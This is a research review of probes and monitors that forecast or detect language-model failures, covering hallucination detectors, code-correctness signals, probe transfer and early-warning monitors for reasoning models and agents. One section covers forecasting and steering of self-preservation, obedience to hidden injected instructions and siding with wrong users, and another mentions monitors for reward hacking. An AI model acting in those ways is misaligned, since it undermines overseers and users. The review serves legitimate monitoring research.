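*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest negative result. It tests five detectors on RAGTruth and on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. The detectors read the finished response, so they detect hallucinations rather than predict them. Three are a linear probe, a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) and a classifier on sparse-autoencoder features. The other two are SAPLMA, Azaria and Mitchell's small neural network, and ReDeEP, the most elaborate, which compares how strongly the model attends to the supplied documents with how much its stored knowledge changes the prediction. The table gives AUROCs for Llama-2-7B.

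| Detector | Fitted and tested on RAGTruth | Fitted and tested on SQuAD | Fitted on RAGTruth, tested on SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.795 | 0.686 | 0.514 |
| Random forest | 0.699 | 0.658 | 0.503 |
| Sparse-autoencoder classifier | 0.711 | 0.668 | 0.485 |
| SAPLMA | 0.749 | – | 0.552 |
| ReDeEP | 0.732 | 0.516 | 0.516 |

In the other direction, from SQuAD to RAGTruth, the linear probe scores 0.448 on Llama-2-7B and 0.537 on Llama-3-8B. ReDeEP does no better in the ordinary SQuAD test than in the transfer test, so the change of dataset doesn't explain its poor result there. On Dolly, a third dataset, ReDeEP's AUROC fell from 0.622 to 0.501 when it kept the settings chosen on RAGTruth. The elaborate methods have no consistent advantage over the linear probe within a dataset either. SAPLMA scores highest on Mistral-7B, and the random forest scores highest on Llama-3-8B.

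Much of the good performance on RAGTruth came from recognising the type of task. Llama-2-7B hallucinated in 86% of its data-to-text responses, 52% of its answers to questions and 46% of its summaries. A rule that flags all data-to-text responses and only those scores 0.712, better than the 0.704 an earlier paper reported for SAPLMA. A linear probe on hidden states can identify data-to-text prompts perfectly, which makes this shortcut easy to use. The shortcut can't explain all the good results on RAGTruth, because the best probe of Rathmayr and colleagues scored 0.838 on summaries alone.

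The transfer results may also exaggerate the failure. For the linear probe and the random forest, many of the reported AUROCs match, to four decimal places, the average recall of the two classes (the share of each class that the detector identifies correctly). That happens when AUROC is calculated from yes/no flags instead of the underlying scores. A detector that flags everything then gets 0.5, even if its scores still rank the responses well. The sparse-autoencoder classifier flagged everything, or nearly everything, in all six tests that moved it between RAGTruth's tasks. SAPLMA also flagged every hallucination on SQuAD at its cut-off, with a precision no better than the base rate. Flags like that would give an AUROC of no more than 0.5, so SAPLMA's 0.552 must come from its underlying scores, which means at least one detector lost most of its ability to rank responses.

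Other methods and datasets give much better results. *TriLens* (2026) measures how uncertain the model's provisional next-token prediction is at each layer. It averages 0.848 across the 12 transfers among four benchmarks, compared with 0.907 when the training and test benchmarks match. SAPLMA averages 0.678 in the same transfers, well above its score on SQuAD. However, that comparison doesn't include a text classifier, and one of the benchmarks is HaluEval, where word overlap alone can separate the supplied answers. *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) reports a loss of only 0.04 to 0.05 when a hallucination predictor moves between TriviaQA and the multiple-choice exam MMLU. Predictors therefore don't always fail to generalize, and the size of the loss depends on what changes between training and testing.

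### Finding the part of a hidden state that controls the answer

A probe can use anything that goes along with success in its training set, including features that play no part in the model's answer. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, try to avoid this by using only the part of the hidden state that controls the answer. They find it by swapping:

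1. Run the model on two inputs, a *base* and a *source*, and pause both runs at the same layer.
2. Replace one part of the base's hidden state with the same part of the source's.
3. Let the base run continue to its answer.
4. Adjust which part to swap, over many pairs, until the base gives the answer that the source's information should produce.

The "part" is a subspace, because a concept rarely sits in a few individual numbers. If the columns of a matrix $R$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace, the swap is

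$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + R R^{\top}(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})$$

If the base state is $(1, 5)$, the source state is $(4, 2)$ and the subspace is the first axis, the new state is $(4, 5)$. It takes the source's value on the first axis and keeps the base's value on the other. In practice an optimiser learns $R$, and the directions need not line up with the axes.

Huang and colleagues then use the subspace to make predictions in two ways. *Counterfactual simulation* takes the subspace values from the input being judged and inserts them into several inputs that the model answered correctly. If the model then consistently gives the answer expected after the swap, it has probably computed the relevant information robustly, and the method predicts success. A *value probe* is a classifier that reads the information directly from the subspace, and its confidence is the forecast.

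The study tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks with ten shifts, choosing changes that shouldn't affect the right answer but lowered the model's accuracy. The table shows half of the shifts. Confidence and simulation each have several variants, and the figure given is for the best variant of each.

| Task and change | Output confidence | Probe at the last prompt token | Counterfactual simulation |
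|---|---|---|---|
| Is the price within a range? Dollar sign becomes a lira sign | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Which name completes the sentence? New language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Facts about entities, new worked examples | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| MMLU, added distracting text | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Following an instruction, longer prompt | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |

On the price task, changing only a currency symbol lowered the ordinary probe's score from 0.955 to 0.627 and counterfactual simulation's score from 0.907 to 0.856. Counterfactual simulation was the best method on eight of the ten shifts.

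Simulation requires more than a probe does. The researcher needs a good idea of how the model solves the task. This is easy to get for price comparisons but hard for MMLU, where the questions share little except their format, and the method gains little on MMLU. Simulation also needs the model's answer and several extra runs, so it is better for checking an answer than for predicting a failure early.

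### The same method on code

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, applied the idea to programming. They had Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b write ten programs per problem, then asked each model to say in one word whether each of its own programs was correct. The models' judgments were mediocre, with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on passing and failing programs) of 57% to 74%.

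In this setup, researchers can try to predict whether the program passes its tests or whether the model's verdict on it is right. The verdict can be right even when the program fails, because the model may correctly reject a broken program.

Campos and colleagues compared six predictors. Confidence is the probability of the model's Yes or No. A linear probe uses the whole hidden state at the point where the model gives its verdict. LAT, which they used only for program correctness, projects the hidden state onto a direction found from differences between passing and failing programs for the same problem. EigenScore measures how widely the hidden states of several sampled programs spread out, so it gives one score per problem rather than per program. The other two are counterfactual simulation and the value probe.

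For the causal methods, they learned a subspace of six directions, using only programs the model had judged correctly. They adjusted the subspace until swapping a source program's values into a base program's run made the model give the source program's verdict. To score a new program by simulation, they inserted its six values into 16 fixed base runs and averaged the probability of the verdict the model had originally given the new program.

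They fitted each predictor on one programming language (Python, C++ or Java) and tested it on another, using different problems for fitting and testing. They also tested whether predictors transfer between LiveCodeBench, which has competition puzzles, and BigCodeBench, which has practical tasks that use software libraries. The table gives AUROCs for predicting whether the verdict is right.

| Model and predictor | Same language | New language | LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench | BigCodeBench to LiveCodeBench |
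|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, confidence | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.552 | 0.669 |
| Qwen3-Coder, linear probe | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.480 | 0.516 |
| Qwen3-Coder, simulation | 0.759 | 0.728 | 0.453 | 0.680 |
| Qwen3-Coder, value probe | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.485 | 0.695 |
| gpt-oss, confidence | 0.542 | 0.536 | 0.598 | 0.544 |
| gpt-oss, linear probe | 0.774 | 0.668 | 0.478 | 0.476 |
| gpt-oss, simulation | 0.808 | 0.691 | 0.572 | 0.556 |
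| gpt-oss, value probe | 0.713 | 0.646 | 0.599 | 0.605 |

On Qwen3-Coder, the value probe stays about 0.09 ahead of confidence when the language changes. Its lead over the best non-causal method is smaller (0.042, with a margin of error of 0.021) but appears in all three splits of the problems. Six random directions at the same layer score 0.48 to 0.61, so the probe's advantage doesn't come from using fewer numbers.

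On gpt-oss, no causal method is significantly ahead of the best non-causal one. Its hidden-state methods still score well above confidence after the language shift, partly because confidence starts near chance. Campos and colleagues made gpt-oss, a reasoning model, answer without reasoning, so these results may not carry over to normal use. In a small test, letting it reason raised its balanced accuracy from 62.4% to 67.8%.

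Even the causal methods are unreliable across benchmarks. For Qwen3-Coder, every predictor trained on LiveCodeBench scores below 0.5 on BigCodeBench, while confidence is still weakly predictive at 0.552.

The gpt-oss results also show a gap in the argument for causal subspaces, because a subspace can control which verdict the model gives without indicating whether that verdict is right. In some later layers, swapping the subspace produced the intended verdict more than 90% of the time, yet the value probe scored only 0.52 to 0.58 on new languages. When the model is confident in a wrong Yes, it will encode Yes just as clearly as when Yes is correct.

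### Recognising hard problems

Predicting whether the program passes looks easier, but the metric is pooled AUROC, which compares programs from all problems together and can be high even if the predictor uses no information about individual programs. With a new language, the value probe scores 0.810 on Qwen3-Coder and confidence scores 0.755. On gpt-oss, no trained method is significantly better than confidence. These predictors also transfer between the two benchmarks.

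Suppose a model writes ten programs for an easy problem, nine of which pass, and ten for a hard problem, one of which passes. A predictor gives every program for the easy problem the same high score and every program for the hard one the same low score. Of the 100 pairs of a passing and a failing program, it ranks 81 correctly, ranks one wrongly and ties 18, for an AUROC of 0.90. But it can't distinguish passing programs from failing ones within either problem, so its within-problem AUROC is 0.5.

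The real data show a similar pattern. On a new language, the probes' pooled AUROCs for program correctness are 0.67 to 0.81, but their within-problem AUROCs are only 0.58 to 0.64. When the language stays the same, a probe on Qwen3-Coder's hidden state at the end of the problem, before any code exists, scores 0.891. The probe on the judging pass, which includes the program, scores 0.886 on the same programs.

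The verdict results have the same weakness. On a new language, all three trained methods have within-problem AUROCs of about 0.62 for Qwen3-Coder, so the causal methods' pooled advantage comes mainly from recognising problems on which the model's verdicts are often wrong. That is useful for deciding which problems need proper testing, but much less useful for choosing the best of ten programs.

Drawing several samples didn't reliably help find the hard problems. EigenScore scored 0.504 on LiveCodeBench for Qwen3-Coder, while confidence averaged over the same programs scored 0.877. On BigCodeBench the two scored nearly the same, at 0.658 and 0.670.

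### Changes of style, subject and language

Switching benchmarks changes several things at once. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) tests three of these changes separately on medical exam questions, using four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. The probe classified answers supplied in the prompt as right or wrong, so it wasn't tested on the models' own errors.

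A probe fitted on textbook-style questions lost an average of 0.095 AUROC on versions of 500 such questions rewritten as patients' questions, clinical notes and casual messages. It lost about 0.03 on unfamiliar medical specialties, and 0.12 and 0.21 on two other exam collections. Rewriting questions from the harder collection in the format of the original one didn't remove the loss, which suggests that the probe relied partly on features of the dataset other than question format, such as how the wrong answers were written.

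The comparison is slightly unfair to the other collections, because Mishra and colleagues used the test questions to choose the best layer for each writing style but kept the layer fixed when they changed the collection. The probe beat two measures of output uncertainty by 0.06 to 0.11, but only matched the probability the model gave to "Yes" when asked whether the answer was correct.

Detector performance usually drops more with a change of language than with a change of style. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) fitted detectors on English activations from four models and found large drops in performance in other languages. Training on several languages together brought the scores close to those of detectors trained on the target language. Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026), in *CrossHallu*, transferred detectors between English questions and their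 Arabic translations, and detection accuracy fell for all six models.

Alansari and colleagues' detectors combine hidden states, attention and token probabilities, so the results don't reflect hidden states alone. Because token probabilities are systematically lower in Arabic, the researchers rescaled the features of each language separately. This requires a batch of responses in the new language, but the responses don't need labels.

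### Keeping a probe after the model changes

Developers update models often, so it would be convenient to keep using the old probe. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) tests this on four base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, with probes that detect harmful requests rather than model errors. Tsatsos applied each probe unchanged to two successors of its base model: a chat model, and a reasoning model made by training the base on text written by DeepSeek-R1.

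The direction from safe to unsafe prompts turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the original prompt set and by −0.015 to +0.053 on a new one. Geometry explains why a large turn can have so little effect. In an idealised case with two round clouds of equal size, a probe turned by 30 degrees keeps $\cos 30° \approx 87\%$ of the separation between them, which would lower an AUROC of 0.90 only to about 0.87. On the reasoning models, the probes kept even more of the separation than expected from their angles. Directions unrelated to safety turned by similar amounts, and the size of the turn didn't predict the change in AUROC.

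Scores depended more on the choice of prompts than on the choice of model. On the original set, where safe prompts also contain alarming words, the base models' probes scored 0.878 to 0.931 and the best text classifier scored 0.728. On the new set, the probes scored 0.669 to 0.840 and the text classifier scored 0.640.

Probes that forecast errors may be harder to reuse, because they often read the position where the model is about to answer. *Represented but misread* (2026) moved probes for a text's authorship between base models and their final post-trained versions. The probes worked almost as well after the move at positions inside the text, but they transferred only partially at the position where the answer forms, and hardly worked there at all for Gemma 3 4B on newspaper text. Tsatsos averaged over the last eight tokens of the raw prompt, without the chat format, which mostly avoided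 that position.

In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) predicted OLMo3-7B's success on benchmarks at different stages of its training, using a small transformer that reads hidden states from every layer. A predictor fitted at 200,000 training steps had an average AUROC of 0.764 across six benchmarks at that stage and 0.751 on the final version. One fitted at 800,000 steps scored 0.789 at that stage, where a linear probe and a fit to the model's loss both scored about 0.58.

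Liu and colleagues conclude that the link between hidden states and success doesn't depend on particular weights. But their noise test suggests that the predictor may mostly recognise hard questions, which tend to stay hard as a model changes. When they added random noise to the 800,000-step model's weights, its average success rate fell from 49.8% to 29.2%, while the predicted rate fell only from 51.6% to 45.6%. The AUROC fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.760. Putting a text classifier through the same updates would test this explanation.

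### Lost rankings, moved thresholds and changed labels

A predictor can do badly on new data for three reasons, and each needs a different repair. If it still ranks failures above successes, a new cut-off may be enough. A new cut-off won't help if the ranking is lost, as it was for the price probe after the currency changed and for the trivia direction when Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues applied it to maths problems. Fitting a new probe on the new data then shows whether there is still a signal to find. For Qwen3-Coder's verdicts on BigCodeBench, even a new probe reaches only 0.639.

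A direction can also rank new examples well even though its old threshold no longer works, as happened when the trivia direction for Ministral 8B was applied to questions about cities. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of unsafe prompts in one dataset, but it caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in the other. A small amount of data can be enough to improve the threshold. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) fine-tuned a model on a few examples, kept its harmful-request probe, and reset only the threshold, using 100 benign prompts. Average balanced accuracy rose from 0.602 to 0.713, although the new threshold made some cases worse.

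*Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) found that a probe trained only on code could detect some hallucinations in ordinary text, but its probabilities were much less well calibrated. Predictors based on outputs can have similar problems. *Continual Calibration* (2026) found that confidence thresholds became outdated as Llama-3 8B learned a series of tasks. A single new threshold for all the tasks still missed the target by 5.6 percentage points, while separate thresholds for each task nearly met it.

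Finally, the label may mean something different in the new data. RAGTruth's annotators checked responses against the supplied documents, but for SQuAD, Dubanowska and colleagues had another language model compare each answer with a reference answer. A detector could be good at finding unsupported passages and still score badly against the SQuAD labels.

The mix of errors that a label covers can also change between benchmarks, even when the label's definition stays the same. The acceptance and accuracy rates that Campos and colleagues report for Qwen3-Coder imply that on LiveCodeBench, the model was wrong about equally often when it said Yes (24%) and when it said No (26%). On BigCodeBench, it was wrong 54% of the time when it said Yes and 26% when it said No, and about 84% of its wrong verdicts were acceptances of broken programs. The LiveCodeBench error rates would not lead a predictor fitted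 on that benchmark to treat a Yes as more likely to be wrong than a No.

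## Following hidden states while a model reasons or acts

A predictor that uses only the question gives every attempt at it the same score, so the randomness of sampling limits its accuracy. A monitor that follows the hidden states while the model works can distinguish between attempts and so exceed that limit. But as the output gets longer, the monitor is more likely to be detecting a mistake, or even a finished answer, that is already visible in the text.

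### When the answer is already in the text

Kirin has published several corrected versions of one study, and the corrections are as useful as the results. The study examines Ouro-RLTT, a *looped* model, which runs the same 48 layers four times for every token. The main task is a synthetic logic puzzle in which each question lists a few facts and rules, and the model has to say whether a statement is true, false or unknown.

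The original test cut each response just before its final-answer line. On 680 questions, a probe on the hidden states reached an AUROC of 0.763, against 0.652 for surface features such as length and token probability. But many responses had already stated their conclusion before the cut, so the probe could succeed by checking an answer instead of predicting one. Other cuts came too early, because the model often writes an empty "FINAL ANSWER:" template before it starts to reason.

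The mistake on the grade-school problems of GSM8K was subtler. To stop the answer from leaking, the program also cut the text off where the reference number first appeared. Kirin computed the labels from that same number, so where the text stopped depended on the label the probe was supposed to predict.

Kirin chose the revised test's 48-token cut without looking at any labels. It was the longest opening in which at least 75% of the training responses had not yet stated an answer. Of the 412 test responses that had not stated an answer by that point, 45 were wrong. On these 412 responses, the probe scores 0.758, and the log-probabilities of the same 48 tokens score 0.515. The program that screens for stated answers missed one answer format, but removing the 15 affected responses hardly changes the gap between the two scores.

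Log-probabilities are a weak baseline here, though. Prompt length and the number of proof steps score 0.686 without access to the model. Kirin therefore generated 1,164 harder questions, fixed the analysis in advance, and added six facts about each question to the baseline.

| Predictor after 48 tokens, harder questions | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Log-probabilities | 0.530 |
| Log-probabilities and facts about the question | 0.681 |
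| Hidden states | 0.683 |
| All of these | 0.734 |

Hidden states add 0.053 to the stronger baseline, with a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.109. Whether the interval excludes zero depends on how the software happens to assign questions to cross-validation groups. When the baseline also includes the hidden state at the end of the prompt, the gain is 0.049 and the interval usually excludes zero, so the opening tokens seem to add a little information beyond what a probe could get from the question alone.

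One of the six facts is the correct option, which nobody would have for a new question. Kirin included it because the hidden states contain it too. A probe trained to predict which option the model would choose shows that they do. On 155 questions that the model went on to answer incorrectly, the probe picked the correct option 70% of the time and the model's actual choice only 17% of the time. The model is usually right, so the probe had apparently learned to identify the correct option, which is a poor guide to the model's choice in the cases that matter, when the model is wrong.

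### Two answers to the same question

For the within-question test, Kirin paired right and wrong answers to the same question and compared their probe scores after 48 tokens. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 test pairs (95% interval 64% to 83%). Using the log-probabilities and question facts instead gave 52%. So the hidden states contain some information about whether a particular attempt will succeed.

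The probe seems to pick up mostly on how early the final answer appears. In 78% of the 237 pairs, it appears earlier in the wrong attempt than in the right one. The probe ranks 76% of those pairs correctly, but only 52% of the others. Kirin ran this check after seeing the main result, so the explanation still needs to be confirmed.

Text classifiers can also detect haste. One that counts words in the prompt and the same 48 tokens ranks 75% of the test pairs correctly, and DeBERTa-v3-large, a text model that Kirin fine-tuned for this task, ranks 72% correctly. Across different questions, DeBERTa scores 0.770 on the first set, about the same as the probe.

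Still, the text readers didn't always match the probe. When Kirin relabelled the first set by each response's first final answer instead of its last, which changed only 77 of 1,745 labels, DeBERTa's score fell to 0.523, while the probe scored 0.777. A fine-tuned 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model did worse than the probe on both sets. Much of the information is in the text, but extracting it reliably may take care.

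The within-question result hasn't been reproduced outside the logic task and this one model. The probe ranks 53% of pairs correctly on GSM8K and 57% with a sister model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking. Both intervals include 50%, which is chance, but they are too wide to rule out a modest effect.

The early probe also loses its advantage once several finished samples are available. Kirin tested a baseline that decides which answers to trust using the agreement among four finished answers, their length and confidence, and facts about the question. Adding the early probe to this baseline made no measurable difference. The probe does carry some information beyond agreement, since it still scores 0.69 among logic answers that matched all the other samples. But only 36 of those 1,855 answers were wrong, so there were few errors left to detect.

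The remaining advantage is lead time, since a warning after 48 tokens could save the tokens needed to finish a bad attempt. In a related test on 180 questions, Kirin started six attempts, kept the two that a different probe scored highest after 80 tokens, finished both, and let the same probe choose between them. This gave the right answer 45.6% of the time, compared with 40.6% when Kirin finished three attempts and let that probe choose. The difference could be chance, and stopping early saved no tokens in this test, using 868 per question against 814.

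### Estimating where the reasoning is heading

A half-finished response can still turn out right or wrong, so labelling it as either is crude. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) instead labelled the end of each sentence with the probability that the model would go on to show a given behaviour. They took ten responses to each prompt, split them into sentences, and had the model finish the response ten more times from each of these points. If seven of the ten continuations showed the behaviour, they labelled that point 70%. A 100-sentence response needs 1,000 continuations, which is far too much computation for a monitor in use, so they trained a linear probe to predict the label from one hidden state at the end of the sentence.

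The study tested four reasoning models of 8 to 32 billion parameters on six behaviours. It used multiple-choice questions for three of them: preferring immediate rewards, self-preservation and seeking wealth. The other three were complying with requests that the model might refuse, obeying instructions hidden in supplied data, and siding with users who were in the wrong. Depending on the model and behaviour, 23% to 88% of prompts produced the behaviour in some responses but not others.

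For one prompt, the model complied in 7 of 10 continuations when its first sentence began "Okay, so I need to" and in 4 of 10 when it began "Alright, so I need to". This is weak evidence that small differences in wording matter a lot, because a gap at least that large would appear about a quarter of the time if both openings had the same true compliance rate of 55%.

The same noise limits how accurate any probe can look. When the true probability is 0.5, even a perfect forecast would differ from a ten-sample label by 0.12 on average. The probes' average error was usually 0.1 to 0.2 on the three free-form behaviours, which is quite good by that standard, and about 0.2 to 0.3 on the multiple-choice questions. They correctly predicted whether the behaviour was more likely than not 64% to 91% of the time.

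Those accuracies depend on the base rate. gpt-oss-20b complied with only 15.7% of the refusal prompts, so always forecasting a refusal would be right for about 84% of its responses. The probes still had a lower average error than a constant forecast in every setting. However, they were not compared with a text classifier, which matters because a model that is about to refuse may already have written that the request looks harmful.

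Kortukov and colleagues also trained the same kind of probe only on hidden states from final answers, where the behaviour is already in the text. It did worse during the reasoning for all six behaviours, and caught up only in the final answer. To see how this can happen, suppose one number in the hidden state records whether the text contains a refusal, and another records which way the model is leaning. The first number is enough to classify finished answers, so a probe trained on them relies on it. During the reasoning, that number is 0 in every run, so the probe can't tell which runs will end in a refusal.

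They conclude that models represent *detection features* and *prediction features* differently. That may be true, but a probe trained on final answers and applied to reasoning also faces a distribution shift, which can make it fail even if the features are the same. Either explanation is a reason to train a forecasting probe on states from before the failure.

They then used the forecasts to steer the model. The model writes several candidates for its next sentence, a small neural network scores the hidden state after each one, and the model continues from the candidate with the highest or lowest predicted chance of the behaviour. Without steering, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B sided with the user in 69.7% of cases. Steering could lower this to 13.8% or raise it to 93.9%. It had less effect on some other behaviours. Qwen3-14B obeyed hidden instructions 79.3% of the time, and steering lowered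 this only to 72.7%.

The usual alternative is to add a direction to the hidden states. On the DeepSeek model, this made the text less natural, as measured by perplexity, in 9 of 12 tests, while choosing among sentences did so in one. But the claim of almost no loss in quality did not hold in two settings, where 15% and 18% of the steered responses no longer followed the required format. On gpt-oss-20b, adding a direction had a stronger effect than choosing among sentences for three behaviours, but broke nearly all the output for the other three.

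These results are better than those of Kirin, who found no consistent gain from adding probe-derived directions. The method shows that the probe's scores help predict what comes next. But it changes only which text the model continues from, so a text classifier that ranked the same candidates might steer the model just as well.

### The failures a correctness probe misses

A forecast of failure is more useful if it also indicates what to do. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, used continuations to sort the wrong solutions of two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on hard maths problems. They split each solution into steps of at least 400 tokens and estimated $V_t$, the chance that a continuation from step $t$ reaches the right answer. The best chance still to come is

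$$V_t^* = \max_{t' \ge t} V_{t'}$$

and a solution counts as lost at the first step where this is 0.1 or less. If the chances at steps 0 to 4 are 0.5, 0.05, 0.6, 0 and 0, the solution is lost at step 3. The dip at step 1 doesn't count, because the model recovered from it.

This gives three kinds of failure. In a *capability gap*, the solution is lost before the model writes anything. In a *near miss*, the solution is never lost, and another try might well succeed. In the third kind, the solution is lost partway through, at what the study calls the PIT step.

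Subhnil and colleagues' main probe predicts whether the final answer is right. After the last step of reasoning, it has an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier using eleven features of the text, such as how often the model backtracks, scores 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. The probe's lead is real but smaller than the 0.05 they had set in advance as the minimum for crediting hidden states.

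With a cut-off of 50%, the probe missed 47% of the larger model's near misses and 81% of the solutions lost partway. Its miss rate for capability gaps was within two percentage points of 81%. The probe is therefore weakest on solutions that the model can no longer fix by continuing. Starting again may still fix a solution lost partway, but a capability gap probably needs a stronger model or a person. A stricter cut-off would catch more of these failures but raise more false alarms.

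This pattern depends on how the probe is built and trained. The main probe scores a solution lost partway above a near miss 76% of the time. Another probe, trained on the same hidden states but with the continuation rates of wrong solutions as labels, does so 40% of the time. The two probes also differ in design, so the labels may not be the only cause of the gap.

Finding the step where a solution was lost was harder. These steps tend to come late, at a median of 70% of the way through for the smaller model and 75% for the larger, so a rule that always guesses a late step, using only the solution's length, is a decent baseline. On 2,289 solutions from the smaller model, a probe trained to find the step failed to beat this rule in all ten runs. Averaging five probes beat it in one of two versions, so the states probably contain some information about the step.

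The labels may be too noisy to show more. If 20% of continuations from some point would succeed, eight tries will all fail 17% of the time, and the point will look as if no continuation from it can succeed. The data were also flawed, because for about half of the solutions the hidden state stored for the final step came from an earlier one. A search that used continuations instead of a probe came within two steps of the correct step in 80.4% of cases, but it used the same continuations that had defined the correct step.

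Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026), in *What Am I Missing?*, tried to use warnings of failure to correct a model's reasoning. They paused models partway through maths problems and had each model write a question about its own reasoning. A probe on the hidden states before and after the question predicted how often the model would finish correctly, before it got any reply. The Brier score was 0.157 for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 0.121 for a 14-billion-parameter one. These scores may be weak evidence of the probe's skill, because a constant forecast of 90% already scores 0.09 on single answers when a model is right 90% of the time, and the larger models were right more often. Intervening when the probe predicted a low chance of success spoiled correct solutions about as often as it fixed wrong ones.

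### How early the alarm comes

Measuring how early a probe warns of a failure requires a failure with a clear start. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) uses responses that get stuck in a loop. On Apertus and Llama models, its probes raised their first alarm a median of 137 to 232 tokens before the loop began. They warned in time on more than half of the failures, well above the rate for random alarms. They also flagged tokens shortly before the loop 1.4 to 3 times as often as earlier ones, which suggests they were responding to something that was building up.

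On a Mistral model, the probes eventually flagged 99% of the failures. But they flagged tokens just before the loop about as often as tokens long before it, so an alarm did not indicate when the loop would start. In another setting, the unchanged Llama and Mistral probes still flagged almost every failure, but they warned in time on only 20% (Llama) and 12% (Mistral) of them. The detection rate alone would not have shown this difference. Monitors meant to stop reward hacking before the model acts also need to be tested on whether they warn in time.

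Hallucinations allow less warning, because an invented name may be only a few tokens long. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built probes that score every token as the model writes. They had Claude 4 Sonnet check names, dates and citations in long answers by searching the web, and trained the probes on the resulting labels. A name's score is the highest score of any token in it, so the probes detect an error as the model writes it, with almost no lead time.

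The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B, then Llama-3.3-70B. The second column is the best of three measures of output uncertainty: perplexity, entropy and semantic entropy. The adapted probe also trains small additions to the model's weights.

| Test | Output uncertainty | Linear probe | Adapted probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.760, 0.714 | 0.854, 0.867 | 0.894, 0.905 |
| Long medical answers | 0.665, 0.647 | 0.856, 0.873 | 0.896, 0.906 |
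| Trivia | 0.938, 0.842 | 0.918, 0.948 | 0.965, 0.983 |
| Maths | 0.852, 0.793 | 0.845, 0.864 | 0.885, 0.875 |

The probes beat the uncertainty measures by a wide margin on long answers, where uncertainty about wording far outweighs uncertainty about facts. For the smaller model, at least one uncertainty measure beats the linear probe on trivia and maths, though on maths only semantic entropy does, and it takes the most compute of the three. Adapted probes also work on answers written by a different model, with an AUROC typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on their own model's answers.

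Even the adapted probes caught only about 70% of invented entities in long answers when set to wrongly flag 10% of real ones. Some of these apparent errors may be labeling mistakes, since the process used to check entities wrongly flagged 15.8% of correct ones in a controlled test. Obeso and colleagues also tried stopping the 70-billion-parameter model mid-answer whenever a token's probe score was too high. Without this monitoring, the model attempted about 80% of a set of hard factual questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Monitoring improved its accuracy on the questions it attempted, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also eliminated about half of the correct answers.

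*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) argues for counting how many false tokens reach the reader before a monitor raises an alarm. It cites an earlier finding that the first token of an invented passage can be detected with an AUROC near 0.8, compared with about 0.5 for later tokens. If that holds generally, a monitor that misses the start of a hallucination won't have a much better chance of catching it later.

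### Agents and robots

An early warning can save a lot of computation in a task with many steps. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) uses probes to abandon agent runs that look likely to fail. On TextCraft, a crafting game played in text, the probes score 0.86 for one model and 0.81 for another after one round. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, a probe on Qwen3-1.7B scores 0.591 after the first round, so stopping runs then would be little better than guessing. Its score reaches 0.896 by the third round.

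A probe can score well just by recognising which tasks are hard. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) sets up the equivalent of the within-question test, comparing hidden states from successful and failed runs of the same task after 1, 3, 5 and 10 turns. Without this kind of check, it is unclear how much the high scores on TextCraft reflect the run itself rather than the difficulty of the task.

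Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Last Step Matters* that an agent's stated confidence and the perplexity of its text don't predict failure early in long research tasks, because agents often abandon one line of search for another. They recommend waiting for the final step and using the agent's confidence at that point to decide whether to start again. Hidden states might predict failure better than these two measures, but no method can predict a change of direction that depends on search results the agent hasn't seen yet.

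The most striking score in this area comes from a study of a *vision-language-action model*, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) covered part of the image with a black rectangle, which cut the success rate of the 7-billion-parameter model OpenVLA from 57% to 17% on five simulated tasks. They then trained a linear probe to recognise the steps shortly before a failure, using a window of 20 steps in training and 15 in the test. The table covers only steps from failed runs. *Action disagreement* measures how much the robot's planned movement varies when the image shifts slightly.

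| Predictor and disturbance | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, black rectangle | 0.972 | 0.352 |
| Difference of averages, black rectangle | 0.654 | 0.057 |
| Action disagreement, black rectangle | 0.496 | – |
| Probe, camera jitter (no retraining) | 0.689 | 0.062 |

AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is roughly a predictor's average precision as its threshold drops until it has caught every pre-failure step. For random scores, it equals the share of steps that are pre-failure. That share seems to be about 3% here, since the weakest monitor in the study has an AUPRC of 0.035. The probe's 0.352 is therefore about ten times chance, but on average nearly two out of three steps it flags are false alarms.

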